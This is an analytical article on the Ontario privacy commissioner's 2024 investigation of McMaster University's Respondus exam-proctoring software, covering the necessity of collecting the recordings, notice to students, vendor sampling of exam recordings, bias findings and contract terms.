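# The Ontario privacy commissioner's investigation of AI exam proctoring at McMaster University

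## McMaster's adoption of AI exam proctoring and the student complaint, 2020–2021

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint PI21-00001* (2024) reports an investigation into two programs that McMaster University, a public university in Hamilton, used to supervise online exams. Respondus LockDown Browser blocks other programs, web searches and copying on a student's computer. Respondus Monitor records the student by webcam and microphone and uses AI to flag possible cheating. The Commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, found that the university could lawfully collect the students' data in this way, but that it had broken Ontario's privacy law on three other points: its notice to students was inadequate, it let the vendor use exam recordings to improve the vendor's software, and its contract did not protect the data well enough.

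The Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA) governs how provincial bodies and universities handle personal information, meaning recorded information about an identifiable individual. A university may collect it only if a statute expressly authorizes the collection, if the information is used for law enforcement, or if it is necessary for a lawfully authorized activity. The university must tell people why it is collecting the information and whom they can ask about it. Without consent, it may generally use the information only for the original purpose or for one the person might reasonably have expected. It must also keep the records secure. The university keeps all these duties when it hires a company to do the work.

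The office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner (IPC) oversees Ontario's access and privacy laws and can investigate a complaint from the public or open a file itself. Respondus, a private company, was outside its jurisdiction, so all the findings and recommendations are addressed to McMaster. The IPC classes the decision as a "Privacy Complaint Report", which reflects its limited force. For breaches like those Kosseim found at McMaster, the Commissioner could then only recommend changes, a limit Kosseim has criticized. The report ends with a request that McMaster report back within six months.

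### An exam under the two programs

Monitor works only with LockDown Browser, which can also run on its own. McMaster University told teaching staff in its *Instructor FAQ* that any test using Monitor also had to use LockDown Browser.

For a midterm that uses both, the course outline should already have mentioned the proctoring. An instructor who followed the university's advice will also have set a practice quiz of one to three questions to reveal technical problems early. McMaster University's *Frequently asked questions*, a page for students, advises sitting in front of a blank wall or a closed door and warning everyone else in the home about the recording.

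The student logs in to Avenue to Learn, McMaster's online course system, and opens the test in LockDown Browser. The student does not need a Respondus account, because the university gives the company the student's name and the course code. For the length of the exam, LockDown Browser changes the computer's settings so that the test fills the screen and the student cannot leave it, search the web, open files, send messages, print, or copy and paste, though the instructor may allow particular websites. According to the IPC, the software does not routinely collect information during the exam, but it does collect some when a student quits early and must give a reason, or when a student asks the Respondus help centre for support.

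Monitor adds the use of a webcam. A start-up sequence checks the webcam and guides the student through any other steps the instructor has chosen. Monitor also captures an image of the student's photo identification. McMaster recommended using its own student card because other documents carry personal information that the card does not.

From then until the end of the exam, Monitor records and analyses sound and video. It makes a temporary template of the student's face so that it can detect someone else taking over. It also tracks facial expression, posture, direction of gaze and speech. McMaster told the IPC that these help to document when a student may have a phone or an unauthorized text, or may be discussing the answers with somebody. They are indirect signs at best, because a student who looks away from the screen may be reading notes or may just be thinking.

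Monitor then compares the student's data with baseline data for all the videos it has analysed and with data from the other people taking the same exam. It weighs the various elements, makes further adjustments and gives the session a review priority, which indicates to the instructor how much attention the session deserves. Kosseim's report outlines this step but does not give the weights or the threshold for flagging an anomaly.

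The webcam turns off automatically when the exam ends, according to Respondus. The instructor can then open a results dashboard to see a report of the moments the software flagged as suspicious. A flag does not establish that a student cheated, and McMaster let instructors decide whether to pursue one. It advised them to talk with the student before approaching the Office of Academic Integrity.

McMaster gave two different accounts of who could watch the recording at this point. In its student FAQ, it said that instructors would have access to the recordings "first and foremost" and would review the footage before deciding whether to pursue a case. But the university told the IPC that instructors could not see a recording unless the Academic Integrity Office authorized it as part of an investigation. It added that it had reviewed recordings in only two investigations since 2020, both of which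 led to misconduct charges. The discrepancy matters to a student whom the software flags for sneezing. Under the FAQ's account, the instructor would watch the video and see the sneeze. If the account given to the IPC is right, the instructor began with a spreadsheet summarizing the flags and the student's explanation of them.

### How McMaster chose Respondus in 2020

McMaster adopted this software because COVID-19 had stopped in-person exams. Some instructors could manage with tools they already had, but the university doubted that those tools would work for every course, including accredited ones. According to McMaster University's *Respondus* page, an internal Online Proctoring Steering Committee ran a pilot and a review in 2020, and the university's IT Executive endorsed the outcome.

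The university reviewed seven products. The student FAQ lists the use of AI rather than human proctors as the first of the committee's priorities. The others were identity checks, integration with Avenue to Learn, accessibility, and privacy and security. The committee therefore seems to have wanted automated surveillance, rather than accepting it as a drawback for lack of a better option.

Before signing with Respondus, McMaster carried out a privacy impact assessment (PIA), a review of a system's risks to personal information. It made a preliminary risk assessment in June 2020 and a deeper analysis later that month, and published a summary on 17 July. According to the IPC, the main findings were that individual students should be able to arrange any accommodation they needed, that Student Accessibility Services should be able to tell the vendor about those needs, that students should have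 to keep the software installed only during the exam, and that course outlines should clearly state when a course used Respondus. Because of the PIA, McMaster also routed students through Avenue to Learn so that they did not have to give Respondus their contact details. The university then took out a one-year licence, which it later renewed.

On 8 July, before the summary came out, McMaster's Senate, its academic governing body, approved a standard paragraph on proctoring for course outlines. The paragraph, which McMaster reproduces on its help site for instructors, warns that software may require students to turn on a camera and present identification, and that it may record their computer activities or lock their browser. It does not mention Respondus or any automated analysis of students' behaviour.

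An instructor could use either program if the course met any one of three criteria. The first was accreditation, since the outside bodies that set standards for programs such as nursing, social work and engineering may require proctored exams. The second was that the course was mandatory for a degree. The third was that the class size or method of assessment required it, as in large classes or in subjects, such as languages, that assess students person to person.

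Kosseim observed that these criteria do not include COVID restrictions, so McMaster could keep using both programs after the pandemic. It did so for years, and did not discontinue Monitor until May 2025. The criteria are also broad. A large first-year course would presumably qualify on size alone, regardless of its subject or how easily the instructor could have set a different kind of exam.

McMaster's advice to instructors was much more cautious than its rule. The MacPherson Institute, the university's teaching centre, asked instructors whether they needed online proctoring and urged them to consider other assessments unless a professional certification required a proctored one. It suggested alternatives such as take-home exams, projects and group work, and reminded instructors that proctoring can add to students' anxiety. The instructor FAQ recommended against proctoring small classes,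 or multiple-choice exams that Avenue to Learn could easily deliver and grade.

Instructors who wanted the software had to apply in advance, say which program they wanted and why, and confirm that they had told their students. An IT manager reviewed each application and consulted the privacy office and the provost's office if it seemed to fall outside the criteria. As the IPC describes it, the review checked whether the course met the criteria, so an instructor who taught a mandatory course would apparently have been approved even if they had ignored the advice about take-home exams.

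Students had much less say. Only those who had registered for academic accommodation could take an alternative version of the test, and McMaster arranged human proctoring over Zoom for 34 of them in 2020–21 and 32 the year after. The university expected everyone else to comply if the course outline mentioned proctoring.

### The students' objections

Students raised privacy concerns while McMaster was still choosing a proctoring product. On 14 June 2020, the McMaster Students Union's elected Student Representative Assembly discussed a possible public statement asking the university to follow certain guidelines when choosing, according to *From advocacy discussions to elections within the assembly* in the student newspaper, *The Silhouette*. The union's *Agendas & Supporting Documents* page lists an "Online Proctoring Document" for that meeting.

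Opinion was divided in the autumn, once exams had begun. One mathematics student told The Silhouette that proctoring would help separate people who did the work from people who cheated. Another, who had just sat a first proctored exam, said that it had encouraged harder study and better focus, but that it was uncomfortable to show the whole room to the camera and to avoid looking away for long. Trevor King, a kinesiology professor, hoped not to use the software because it would add stress to an already stressful situation. A student columnist with a disability that affects concentration objected that eye-tracking software disadvantages anyone who cannot look at a screen for hours.

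*Respect students' privacy and stop the use of intrusive proctoring software*, a petition that McMaster students addressed to the university during a fall term taught online, went much further and drew 3,125 supporters. It asked for an immediate stop to invasive proctoring and a ban on both video capture and lockdown browsers. Much of the text consists of extracts from vendors' policies, some of which did not describe McMaster's arrangements. For example, the petition cited a default retention period of five years for Monitor, but McMaster's student FAQ gives twelve months. It also cited Respondus's statement that it might share random samples of recordings with researchers, a practice that was part of what Kosseim later found unlawful.

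The dispute intensified after a CHEM 1AA3 midterm on 6 February 2021. In The Silhouette's *Students raise concerns about proctoring software*, an unnamed student said their laptop had shut down straight after the test. The student had heard from many others about slow or crashing computers, emails about compromised passwords and contact attempts from unknown numbers, and said 16 of those with technical problems had gone to the chemistry department. The department referred them to technical support or to Respondus. Jay Robb, a spokesperson for the faculty of science, said the department took the concerns seriously and would keep using LockDown Browser, with an extra 30 minutes on exams for technical problems.

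The evidence that Respondus caused these problems is thin. It comes mostly from one person's second-hand account, and Simranjeet Singh, who co-led the assembly's science caucus, accepted that students may have blamed the software for unrelated faults. McMaster's student FAQ reported no evidence of damaged files. In an explanation published for students, the university's IT service blamed the combination of Respondus with old or outdated computers rather than Respondus itself. That may well be correct, but it would not have helped a student who had an old laptop and a compulsory exam.

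On 22 February the assembly issued a statement calling on McMaster to answer the concerns about privacy and security, and to offer another form of assessment to every student who did not consent to LockDown Browser. Christy Au-Yeung, the science caucus's other co-leader, said it had been hard to find out how the university protected students' privacy on Respondus. Kosseim later faulted McMaster's notice on similar grounds. *The Silhouette*'s story refers only to LockDown Browser, though Monitor, which films students, raises the more serious privacy questions.

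McMaster's president, David Farrar, addressed the matter at Senate on 10 March. McMaster University's *Senate Minutes* (2021) record that Farrar thanked the students who had spoken up and described two new infographics, a revision of the FAQs and a review group with student members. The university was also reassessing its contract, which was due to end that August. Farrar described the assembly's motion as a request for better communication, clarity and information. The assembly had also asked for a right to refuse, which none of the measures in the minutes provided.

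Remote proctoring drew similar objections well beyond Hamilton. *The Surveillant University* (Scassa, 2022) described widespread concern that the practice breaches privacy and data protection rights and raises serious discrimination issues.

### From a student's complaint to a Commissioner's file

In January 2021, before the chemistry midterm, a McMaster student complained to the IPC that the university was collecting student data inappropriately through the software. The student was also unsure how McMaster used, disclosed and disposed of the data.

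The student did not consent to the IPC giving McMaster their name or a copy of the complaint. The IPC therefore closed the student's file and opened a new one on the Commissioner's own initiative, which let it question the university about the software without revealing who had complained. The new file concerned McMaster's use of the two programs in general, and the report makes no finding about any one student's exam.

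Commissioner Kosseim signed the report on 28 February 2024, more than three years after the complaint. Ontario had begun to lift its pandemic restrictions in January 2022, but McMaster was still using both programs, so Kosseim had to decide whether the university could keep recording students at home now that it could hold exams in person again.

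## The 2024 finding that collecting exam recordings was lawful

Section 38(2) of FIPPA determines whether a public body may collect personal information at all. It was the most important provision in the McMaster investigation because Ontario's privacy laws let the Commissioner order an end to unlawful collection. An earlier commissioner, Ann Cavoukian, first used that power in 2007, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Commissioner Ann Cavoukian issues seminal Order*. She ordered the City of Ottawa and its police to stop collecting extensive data about people who sold used goods and to destroy what they already held. If Kosseim had found that McMaster had no right to record its students, she could have ordered it to stop, whereas the breaches she did find led only to recommendations.

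The section covers only personal information, so Kosseim first decided which data qualified. McMaster agreed that the video recordings, course information and biometric data were personal information, but took no position on students' names. Kosseim found that the names qualified because they appeared alongside course information. She also included the sound recordings and the image of each student's photo identification.

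McMaster then had to justify the collection under one of FIPPA's three grounds, of which only express authorization and necessity were relevant. For express authorization, it cited section 13(h) of the McMaster University Act, which gives its Senate power to "conduct examinations and appoint examiners". Since at least 1996, the IPC has required either a statute that describes the types of personal information, or a statute that mentions the activity together with a regulation that specifies the information. Justice Feldman (2007) adopted this reading for the Court of Appeal for Ontario in *Cash Converters Canada Inc. v. Oshawa (City)*. The McMaster University Act mentions examinations but not the personal information to be collected for them, and the university identified no regulation that specified it. The collection was therefore not expressly authorized, so McMaster had to show that it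 was necessary.

### The necessity test and the second-hand shops

Kosseim took the necessity test from the same judgment. The Ontario city of Oshawa had licensed second-hand dealers since 1974 and required them to keep a register of purchases that police could inspect. In 2004 it passed a stricter by-law that required dealers to record each seller's name, gender, date of birth, address, telephone number and approximate height, and to check three pieces of identification. Dealers had to send all this to the police electronically, daily if the city clerk required it, and pay up to a dollar per record. A software vendor had promoted the system to the city and the police. Cash Converters, a chain of second-hand stores, and its Oshawa franchisee asked a court to strike down these provisions.

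The city defended the by-law as consumer protection, arguing that people with stolen goods would avoid dealers who reported them. Feldman accepted that the city had the power to license dealers for this purpose, and declined to judge how well the by-law would work. But the municipal privacy statute, which has the same three grounds as FIPPA, also required the city to show that it needed each item or class of information. It was not enough for the information to be helpful, and if the city could achieve its purpose another way, it had to do so.

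Oshawa could not meet this condition. It presented evidence that computers would improve on the old records and save police officers a trip to the shops. The franchisee had bought more than 28,000 items in 2003, and police had seized 30 of them, worth about $1,200 in total. The city had no evidence that the trade in stolen goods was growing or that electronic reporting deterred thieves better than the old register. The court declared the challenged provisions of no effect.

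### Applying the test to the two programs

Kosseim divided the test into two questions: whether the activity was lawfully authorized, and whether the university needed the information to administer it properly. She readily answered yes to the first. Ontario's Legislation Act provides that a power to do something includes the necessary incidental powers, and the power to hold exams plainly includes supervising them. Kosseim knew of no rule that confined supervision to a physical room.

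McMaster's authority to collect the recordings did not end when campuses reopened. Kosseim accepted that the university could have legitimate reasons other than COVID to keep the software. McMaster supplied statistics showing that academic misconduct cases had been rising, with a spike in 2020–21. It attributed the increase to several causes, some of which would outlast the pandemic: messaging apps, companies that help students cheat, changing attitudes, more online testing and greater pressure on students.

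The second question was easy to answer for LockDown Browser. The software keeps students from using outside resources, roughly as an exam room does, and collects little beyond a name and a course number. Kosseim found this collection "necessary and proportional", whether students sat the exam in person or online.

Kosseim found that Monitor needed each kind of data for a specific task. It needed identification to establish who was taking the test, and facial expression, posture, gaze and speech for its algorithm to assess. Without the recordings, instructors could not check flagged sessions and the university could not provide human oversight. Kosseim therefore concluded that the data were "technically necessary" and that collecting them was lawful under current law, both during and after the pandemic. She limited the finding to Respondus, so other proctoring software would need a separate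 analysis.

### What the recordings were necessary for

The difference in wording between the two findings is important. Kosseim compared LockDown Browser with an ordinary exam, but for Monitor considered only what the software needed to function. Almost any product could pass the second test if it collected only what its own design used. If a vendor's program also measured students' heart rates and fed them to its algorithm, the heart rates would be technically necessary. The sellers' details in Oshawa were technically necessary too, since the police could hardly have run a database of sellers without them.

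Whether McMaster had an alternative to Monitor depends largely on how one describes the activity. If it is examining students, McMaster could use a supervised hall. If it is supervising exams online, McMaster could use human proctors on Zoom, as it already did for a few dozen students with accommodations. There is no alternative only if the activity is supervising exams with Monitor. Kosseim described it as "conducting and proctoring online exams", which leaves the Zoom option open, but did not consider that option. Kosseim had quoted in full the rule about choosing another route, but did not apply it to Monitor.

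This approach has a reasonable defence. The IPC often takes a public body's program as given and examines each item of information separately. Feldman cites a case in which a Toronto housing corporation wanted vehicle ownership and insurance papers from tenants who applied for parking stickers. The commissioner at the time allowed it to collect the ownership papers but not the insurance papers, and did not ask whether the garage could have been managed differently. A commissioner who decided that a chemistry course did not need a remote exam would be making an academic decision, and universities have broad powers to make those decisions themselves.

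Unlike Oshawa, McMaster also had evidence of a real problem. Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a critic of remote proctoring, collected more of this evidence. In one 2020 study, 62% of the undergraduates surveyed admitted to cheating at least occasionally, and much more of the cheating happened in exams without a proctor. In another, researchers compared two online courses that differed only in whether they used proctoring, and found strong evidence of cheating in the course without it. A court in Amsterdam had also accepted the need for proctoring when it refused to stop the University of Amsterdam from using Proctorio, a competing product. Zoom would be a poor substitute in a class of several hundred, because someone would have to watch hundreds of small video windows.

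If a university kept the flags but discarded the recordings, an accused student would have less evidence to point to. When an algorithm raises suspicions about people, it is better to keep a record that a human can use to check those suspicions.

This last argument is sound only if McMaster needed the algorithm. The broader defence has a similar gap, because McMaster's broad power to hold exams settles the question of authority but does little to show necessity. In *Cash Converters*, the court deferred to the city on whether it had the power to pass the by-law, but it required the city to prove necessity and cited Supreme Court decisions that call for a narrow reading of exceptions to privacy rights.

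The misconduct statistics have the same limitation, since they show that McMaster had a problem but not that Monitor reduced it. Cases peaked in the academic year when the university introduced the software, perhaps because more students cheated or because the university caught more of them. To justify Monitor under the Oshawa test, one would want to know how much more cheating it prevented than LockDown Browser or a human proctor would have. Kosseim's report does not make this comparison.

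Scassa proposed a two-stage framework, drawn from human rights law, that makes this comparison central. The necessity stage is looser than Ontario's test because a measure need only be reasonably necessary to a pressing objective. Universities pass this stage because cheating is a serious concern. The proportionality stage is harder to pass. The measure must be rationally connected to its objective, impair rights as little as possible, and cause no harm out of proportion to the objective.

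AI proctoring does badly at this second stage. The software watches one student continuously, usually at home, while a proctor in a university hall glances over many students and records none of them. Scassa also thought that universities should carry a heavier burden once the initial emergency had passed and they had time to plan. They could build question banks so that each student received a different test, supervise over Zoom, or set other kinds of assessment. York University in Toronto had already decided to keep browser locks and drop remote proctoring except in special circumstances. Scassa concluded that AI-enabled proctoring was "difficult, if not impossible, to justify".

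Scassa was not interpreting FIPPA, and section 38(2) does not mention proportionality, so the framework cannot show that Kosseim misapplied the statute. Kosseim may have had this limit in mind when writing that the collection was lawful "under current law". However, the rule about choosing another route, which was already part of Ontario law, partly overlaps with Scassa's second stage. Kosseim later recommended that students be able to choose an in-person exam, which implies that another route existed for many of them.

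### Two recordings in more than three years

McMaster's account of how it used the recordings weakens the case for collecting them. The university had used them in only two investigations since 2020, though it called them integral to the evidence in both. It also said that the software deterred cheating because students knew that someone could view their actions.

Two reviews is very few, given that McMaster filmed everyone who took a Monitor exam. The number resembles the 30 seized items in Oshawa, but the comparison is imperfect because the seizures indicated how common the problem was before the new by-law, while the two reviews show how often McMaster used what it had collected. The low number is consistent with deterrence, but equally consistent with instructors ignoring the flags or settling them by talking to students.

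The number weakens the argument from human oversight more. Kosseim justified the recordings by saying that instructors needed them to check the algorithm, but McMaster told the IPC that instructors could see them only during a formal investigation. In practice, then, almost nobody was checking flags against the video.

Unreviewed flags seem to be common elsewhere. Scassa reports that schools and testing bodies reviewed only about 11% of the sessions that AI tools had tagged for ProctorU, another proctoring company, and that a review at the University of Iowa found that only 14% of instructors checked their flags. ProctorU stopped selling AI-only proctoring partly for this reason. At McMaster, a student could at least explain a flag in conversation before any charge, which is a real safeguard but does not depend on the recording.

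In its response to a draft of the report, McMaster claimed complete discretion to use proctored online exams, "prioritizing administrative efficiency and commercial viability, irrespective of necessity". Kosseim was troubled by this and replied that the necessity requirement applied regardless of any efficiency or commercial advantage, and that the university had to demonstrate that it was meeting its obligations. Her reply is plainly right, since Oshawa's unsuccessful case rested almost entirely on efficiency. But it is hard to square with her finding on Monitor. McMaster's claim that it could use a tool whether or not it needed to gives some reason to doubt that it looked for an alternative, and Kosseim did not require it to show that it had.

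### Evidence of false flags and bias

Kosseim warned that Monitor might wrongly flag students for cheating because of their constant movement, bias in its training data or faulty inferences. The report gives no figures for how many McMaster students the software flagged, or how many of those flags were wrong.

The best figures from the period come from *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), a study at the University of Louisville in Kentucky. It examined Monitor's reports on about 357 students, using one exam from each of four large science and technology courses in autumn 2020. The researchers classified each student's skin tone from the photograph that Monitor takes at the start of the exam. Two raters agreed exactly only 47% of the time when classifying a sample of 40 students, so the researchers merged six categories into three: 41 students with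 darker skin, 187 with medium and 129 with lighter.

Monitor gave 82% of students a low priority for review. Students with darker skin were significantly more likely to receive a medium or high priority. They averaged 6.07 flags per exam, compared with 1.91 for students with medium skin tones and 1.19 for those with lighter skin. Flags covered 7.64% of their exam time, compared with 1.56% for students with lighter skin. Men and women did not differ overall, but women with the darkest skin were far more likely to have their sessions marked for review than men with dark skin or students with lighter skin.

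These gaps are large, but the darker-skinned group was small and included only 24 women, all at one university. The study also counted flags rather than proven errors, and some flags recorded only a dropped internet connection. The researchers suspected that facial detection caused the gaps, since the software raises a flag when it stops detecting a face.

Respondus's own research gives that suspicion some support. In 2022 its chief executive and chief scientist published a fairness study based on the Casual Conversations dataset. As Kosseim noted, they found a higher error rate for the darkest skin tones in poor lighting, which students who take exams at home often have. Respondus describes its remedies on its web page *Algorithm Fairness*. They include training on real annotated data and using supplemental algorithms for unusual environments. Both studies are several years old, and their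 figures may not describe current versions of Monitor.

The University of Denver's *Inclusive Use of Proctoring Technology* advises instructors to turn off Monitor's facial detection because it is likely to wrongly flag students of colour, students who move to concentrate, and students with basic equipment. If Monitor still works with facial detection off, it is hard to see why collecting data for that feature was necessary, even by the functional test, unless the setting only turns off the alerts while the analysis keeps running.

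*Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) examined whether the gender, age or nationality of proctors and test takers affects proctors' decisions. In that setting, proctors combine AI signals with their own evaluation of test takers' behaviour. McMaster left the equivalent judgment to individual instructors, most of whom presumably had no training in it.

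Kosseim cited the Louisville research, along with concerns that the software may misread the movements or speech of students with disabilities, only to support the recommended safeguards, not for the finding on necessity. Under the functional test, the accuracy of an algorithm's flags doesn't affect necessity, because the algorithm needs the same data whether they are right or wrong.

### The Bocconi decision

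Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, reached the opposite result on the same company's software. In September 2021, it fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 after a student's complaint, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. EDRi's *No biometric surveillance for Italian students during exams* (2021) reports that the university had not informed students adequately and had no legal basis for processing their biometric data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits such processing unless a specific exception applies. In a later case about another university, the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 gennaio 2026* (2026) explains that a university needs a legal provision that expressly covers biometric data, that students' consent is no substitute, and that two courts, including Italy's highest, the Corte di Cassazione, have upheld the Bocconi decision.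 The high court's official summary of its ruling, *Riservatezza* (2024), adds that the rules on biometric data apply to this kind of proctoring even if a human makes the final check. McMaster also lacked express authority, but section 38(2) allowed it to rely on necessity instead and set no stricter test for biometric data. The Italian decision did not rule out browser locks, and Bocconi University (2025) lists LockDown Browser among the systems it uses for written exams that students take in the classroom on their own devices.

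## The 2024 findings against McMaster: notice, vendor use of recordings and the contract

Kosseim accepted that McMaster could collect the recordings, but FIPPA also governed what the university told students about the recordings, who could use them, and how the university protected them while Respondus held them.

### What McMaster told its students

Under section 39(2), a university that collects personal information must tell the person its legal authority for doing so and the principal purposes for which it intends to use the information. It must also give the title, business address and business telephone number of an official who can answer questions.

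McMaster's general statement on collecting personal information cited the McMaster University Act as the legal authority and listed various academic and administrative uses, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. It referred questions to the University Registrar or the University Secretary but gave no telephone number for either. During the investigation, McMaster added a contact person's name, title, email address and telephone number to its online notice. Kosseim accepted this correction, although the statute requires a business address and she mentions only an email address.

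The remaining defect concerned the purposes. The general statement was not specific to proctoring, so students had to look elsewhere for the details, including in an introduction to Respondus and the student FAQ. Kosseim thought this material was useful. But because the recordings were so sensitive, she found that making students consult several sources to learn every purpose did not satisfy the "spirit and intent" of the requirement.

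McMaster told students in its FAQ that Respondus collected "anonymized, aggregated data on the use of its service" to improve performance. But Respondus reserved the right in its terms to sample the video and audio recordings themselves. A student who relied on the FAQ would not have known that someone might watch their exam recording. This inaccuracy weakens an objection McMaster could have made, that section 39(2) does not require a single document and covers only principal purposes.

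Kosseim's first recommendation was that McMaster consolidate its notice for Monitor in plain language, either in one document or in several with clear cross-references. The University of Winnipeg's *Respondus Privacy Notice* comes close to this. It gives the legal authority under Manitoba's privacy statute, states that Respondus keeps the data on American servers for six months after the exam, and links to the company's page about Monitor.

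### Random samples for product improvement

Under section 41(1), a university without a student's consent may generally use their data only for the purpose it was collected for or a consistent one. LockDown Browser easily met this condition because it used a small amount of data only to run the exam. Kosseim also accepted that Monitor's analysis of students' sessions used their data for proctoring. She then considered whether Respondus used the data for anything else.

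Under its terms of use, Respondus could take random samples of video and audio recordings to improve Monitor. It could also share them with researchers under contract, who had to keep the recordings confidential and use them only for Respondus's work. Respondus staff could review recordings to improve system performance or modify the product. Ontario Tech University similarly told its students that research institutions or biometric experts working for Respondus would have access to recordings.

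Kosseim concluded that Respondus was using at least some test takers' data to improve its services. She did not say how many recordings the company sampled or whether any came from McMaster. Her evidence came from documents, and the key clause describes what Respondus "may" do. This evidence shows that McMaster had allowed the practice, but not how often it happened.

In *AI on campus*, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's blog post about the case, Kosseim called this use of recordings without consent the most concerning problem she had found.

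### Whether an unnamed recording is anonymous

Respondus argued that nobody could identify the students in the samples. It did not give researchers the students' names, courses, institutions, grades or identification photos. McMaster likewise called this a use of anonymized data rather than personal information.

Kosseim rejected the argument that video samples were anonymous, because a recording can identify a student without a name attached. McMaster had already agreed that the full videos were personal information, which made it hard to argue that samples of them were anonymous. The IPC had also reached the same view of recordings in earlier cases.

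The vendor's argument has some practical merit, because a contracted researcher who watches a clip of an unnamed student will probably never learn who the student is. But FIPPA's definition of personal information depends on whether the individual is identifiable, and a classmate could identify the student at once. Respondus could blur the face, but the clip would then be of little use for improving software that detects faces.

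Recommendation 3, which deals with this dispute, is that McMaster seek confirmation that Respondus will treat all recordings, "regardless of length", and any inferences drawn from them as personal data. This wording would prevent the company from arguing that a few seconds of video are not personal data.

### What students could reasonably expect

Even if the samples were personal information, Respondus could use them without consent as long as product improvement was consistent with proctoring. Under section 43, a use is consistent only if the individual "might reasonably have expected" it. In Kosseim's view, students would expect their university to limit the use of their information to what it needed to run exams with integrity, not to let a vendor use their recordings for the vendor's own commercial purposes.

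Kosseim did not survey students, and her standard seems to be what they had a right to expect rather than what they would have predicted. One could object that Respondus had published the practice and that people now commonly expect software companies to learn from their customers' data. But her reading is sensible, because if common practice settled the question, companies could make almost any use of data reasonable by all adopting it.

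It is unclear whether McMaster could have solved the problem by telling students about the sampling. Section 43 depends on what students expect, and clear notice would change that. Kosseim did not address this directly, but her recommendation requires consent, which suggests that she did not consider better notice sufficient.

She found no way for students to consent to this use or opt out of it. Accepting the vendor's terms as a whole would be poor evidence of consent, since a student with an exam to write has little choice. Under the current terms (Respondus, 2026), students must accept everything, so they cannot use Monitor for the exam and refuse only the sampling. Anyone who later changes their mind must contact the institution and may be unable to complete the course.

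Kosseim's description of product improvement as a commercial purpose is accurate but incomplete, because students would also benefit if Monitor wrongly flagged fewer of them. Recordings from badly lit bedrooms might help Respondus reduce the errors it had found for darker skin, and the students whom the software serves worst might be the least willing to volunteer theirs. Even so, Respondus should ask for consent carefully or pay people for test footage rather than take recordings from a compulsory exam. It had used an outside dataset for its own fairness study, so it did not depend entirely on students' recordings.

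The same fairness study stated that Respondus used no data from the European Union, California and certain other regions for research or product improvement. Kosseim had already found a breach when she cited this statement to show that Respondus could apparently provide Monitor in Ontario without using data for those purposes.

The company's contracts support her. Respondus' *Data Processing Agreement (USA)* (2023) allows the company to remove identifying details from students' data and use the result to maintain and improve its services. The European version (Respondus, 2023), which took effect on the same day, does not include that permission.

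In recommendation 2, Kosseim advised McMaster to get a written undertaking from Respondus to stop using students' personal information to improve its services, and to stop disclosing it to subcontractors for research, unless students consented. She set no deadline, but if Respondus did not promptly give the undertaking and act on it, McMaster should stop using Monitor until it had a new, specific agreement containing these and other protections.

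Respondus has kept the sampling clause in its general student terms. It also lists internal research and improving Monitor among its purposes for processing students' data in a June 2026 privacy supplement. Its terms vary by region and institution, so these documents do not show what it now does with recordings from Ontario.

### A licence for the other program

McMaster was responsible for how its vendor handled the data. The Court of Appeal for Ontario applied the same principle in 1999, when it held that a public board controlled the audio tapes of its hearings even though a private court reporter had made them. The court said the board should ensure, by contract if necessary, that the reporter used the tapes only for the board's purposes. Ontario's regulations also require reasonable measures to prevent unauthorized access to records and set rules for destroying personal information securely.

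McMaster had signed a licence for LockDown Browser that dealt mainly with the price and the right to use the software. It described Monitor as an optional companion service with separate terms of use, although Monitor accounted for most of the cost. McMaster gave the IPC no separate agreement for Monitor, the more intrusive of the two programs, so Kosseim concluded that Respondus's standard online terms applied. Institutions accepted those terms by using the service.

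The standard terms incorporated Respondus's privacy policy and data processing agreement. Kosseim found no sign that they incorporated a separate web page about privacy in Monitor, where the company promised to delete its temporary template of a student's face within two days of the exam. McMaster would have found a promise outside the contract harder to enforce. Kosseim still counted it in Respondus's favour when she assessed the company's use of facial data. Respondus's terms dated 27 February 2024, the day before Kosseim signed her report, do require institutions to agree to the Monitor page (Respondus, 2024).

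### Eight headings from a casino hack

Kosseim assessed the terms under eight headings from PR16-40, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* on a 2016 cyberattack at Casino Rama. A private company ran the casino for the Ontario Lottery and Gaming Corporation, a public body. The hacker released the personal information of about 10,990 people. The investigator, Lucy Costa, found that the operating agreement did not contain the term "personal information". She took her framework from a 2012 investigation of Ontario's hunting and fishing licence system, in which the ministry's contract was strong on almost every point.

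Respondus's terms were much better than the casino's, but they had gaps:

| Heading | What the terms provided | Kosseim's assessment | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | McMaster owns the data; Respondus has a licence to use them to provide the service | Sufficient | None |
| Confidential information | Respondus protects personal data but appears to treat sampled recordings as de-identified | Insufficient | 3 |
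| Collection, use and disclosure | Respondus limits its own access to the data but may use recordings for product improvement | Insufficient for recordings | 2 |
| Compelled disclosure | Respondus checks that official requests are valid; Kosseim found no duty to notify McMaster | Insufficient | 4 |
| Subcontracting | The hosting company must meet consistent data protection terms, but researchers may receive samples | Insufficient for research | 2 |
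| Security | Respondus undertakes to use measures such as encryption and regular testing, and to report breaches | No defect identified | None |
| Audits | McMaster may submit questions once a year; Respondus must keep records available for audit | No defect identified | None |
| Retention and destruction | Respondus deletes data when the chosen retention period ends, or on request | Annual deletion needed, at minimum | 5 and 6 |

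Three of the contract's defects, under confidentiality, use and subcontracting, come from the same clause on sampling the recordings. An undertaking from Respondus not to sample them would have fixed much of what was wrong with the contract.

The finding on compelled disclosure is hard to reconcile with Respondus' *Data Processing Agreement (USA)* (2018), in which the company promised to notify its customer of any legal demand for data as soon as practicable, unless the law prohibited this. The 2023 edition contains the same promise. Kosseim does not say which edition she read, and her quotations match the 2018 text in some places and the 2023 text in others. She may have read an edition from between the two that lacked the clause, or she may have overlooked it.

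Recommendation 4 would have been worthwhile in either case. Besides prompt notice, it calls for Respondus to disclose only what the law compels. Respondus's February 2024 terms allow it to disclose recordings to comply with "a governmental request", which need not be legally binding.

Kosseim described the security terms without criticizing them. The measures are reasonable as written, but the February 2024 terms also put the risk of using Monitor on institutions and exclude Respondus's liability for security breaches and misused information. If the edition that applied to McMaster had the same exclusion, the university had little recourse if Respondus broke its security promises. Costa had wanted the lottery corporation's contract to provide timely and effective remedies if the casino operator failed to show that it had acted on audit recommendations.

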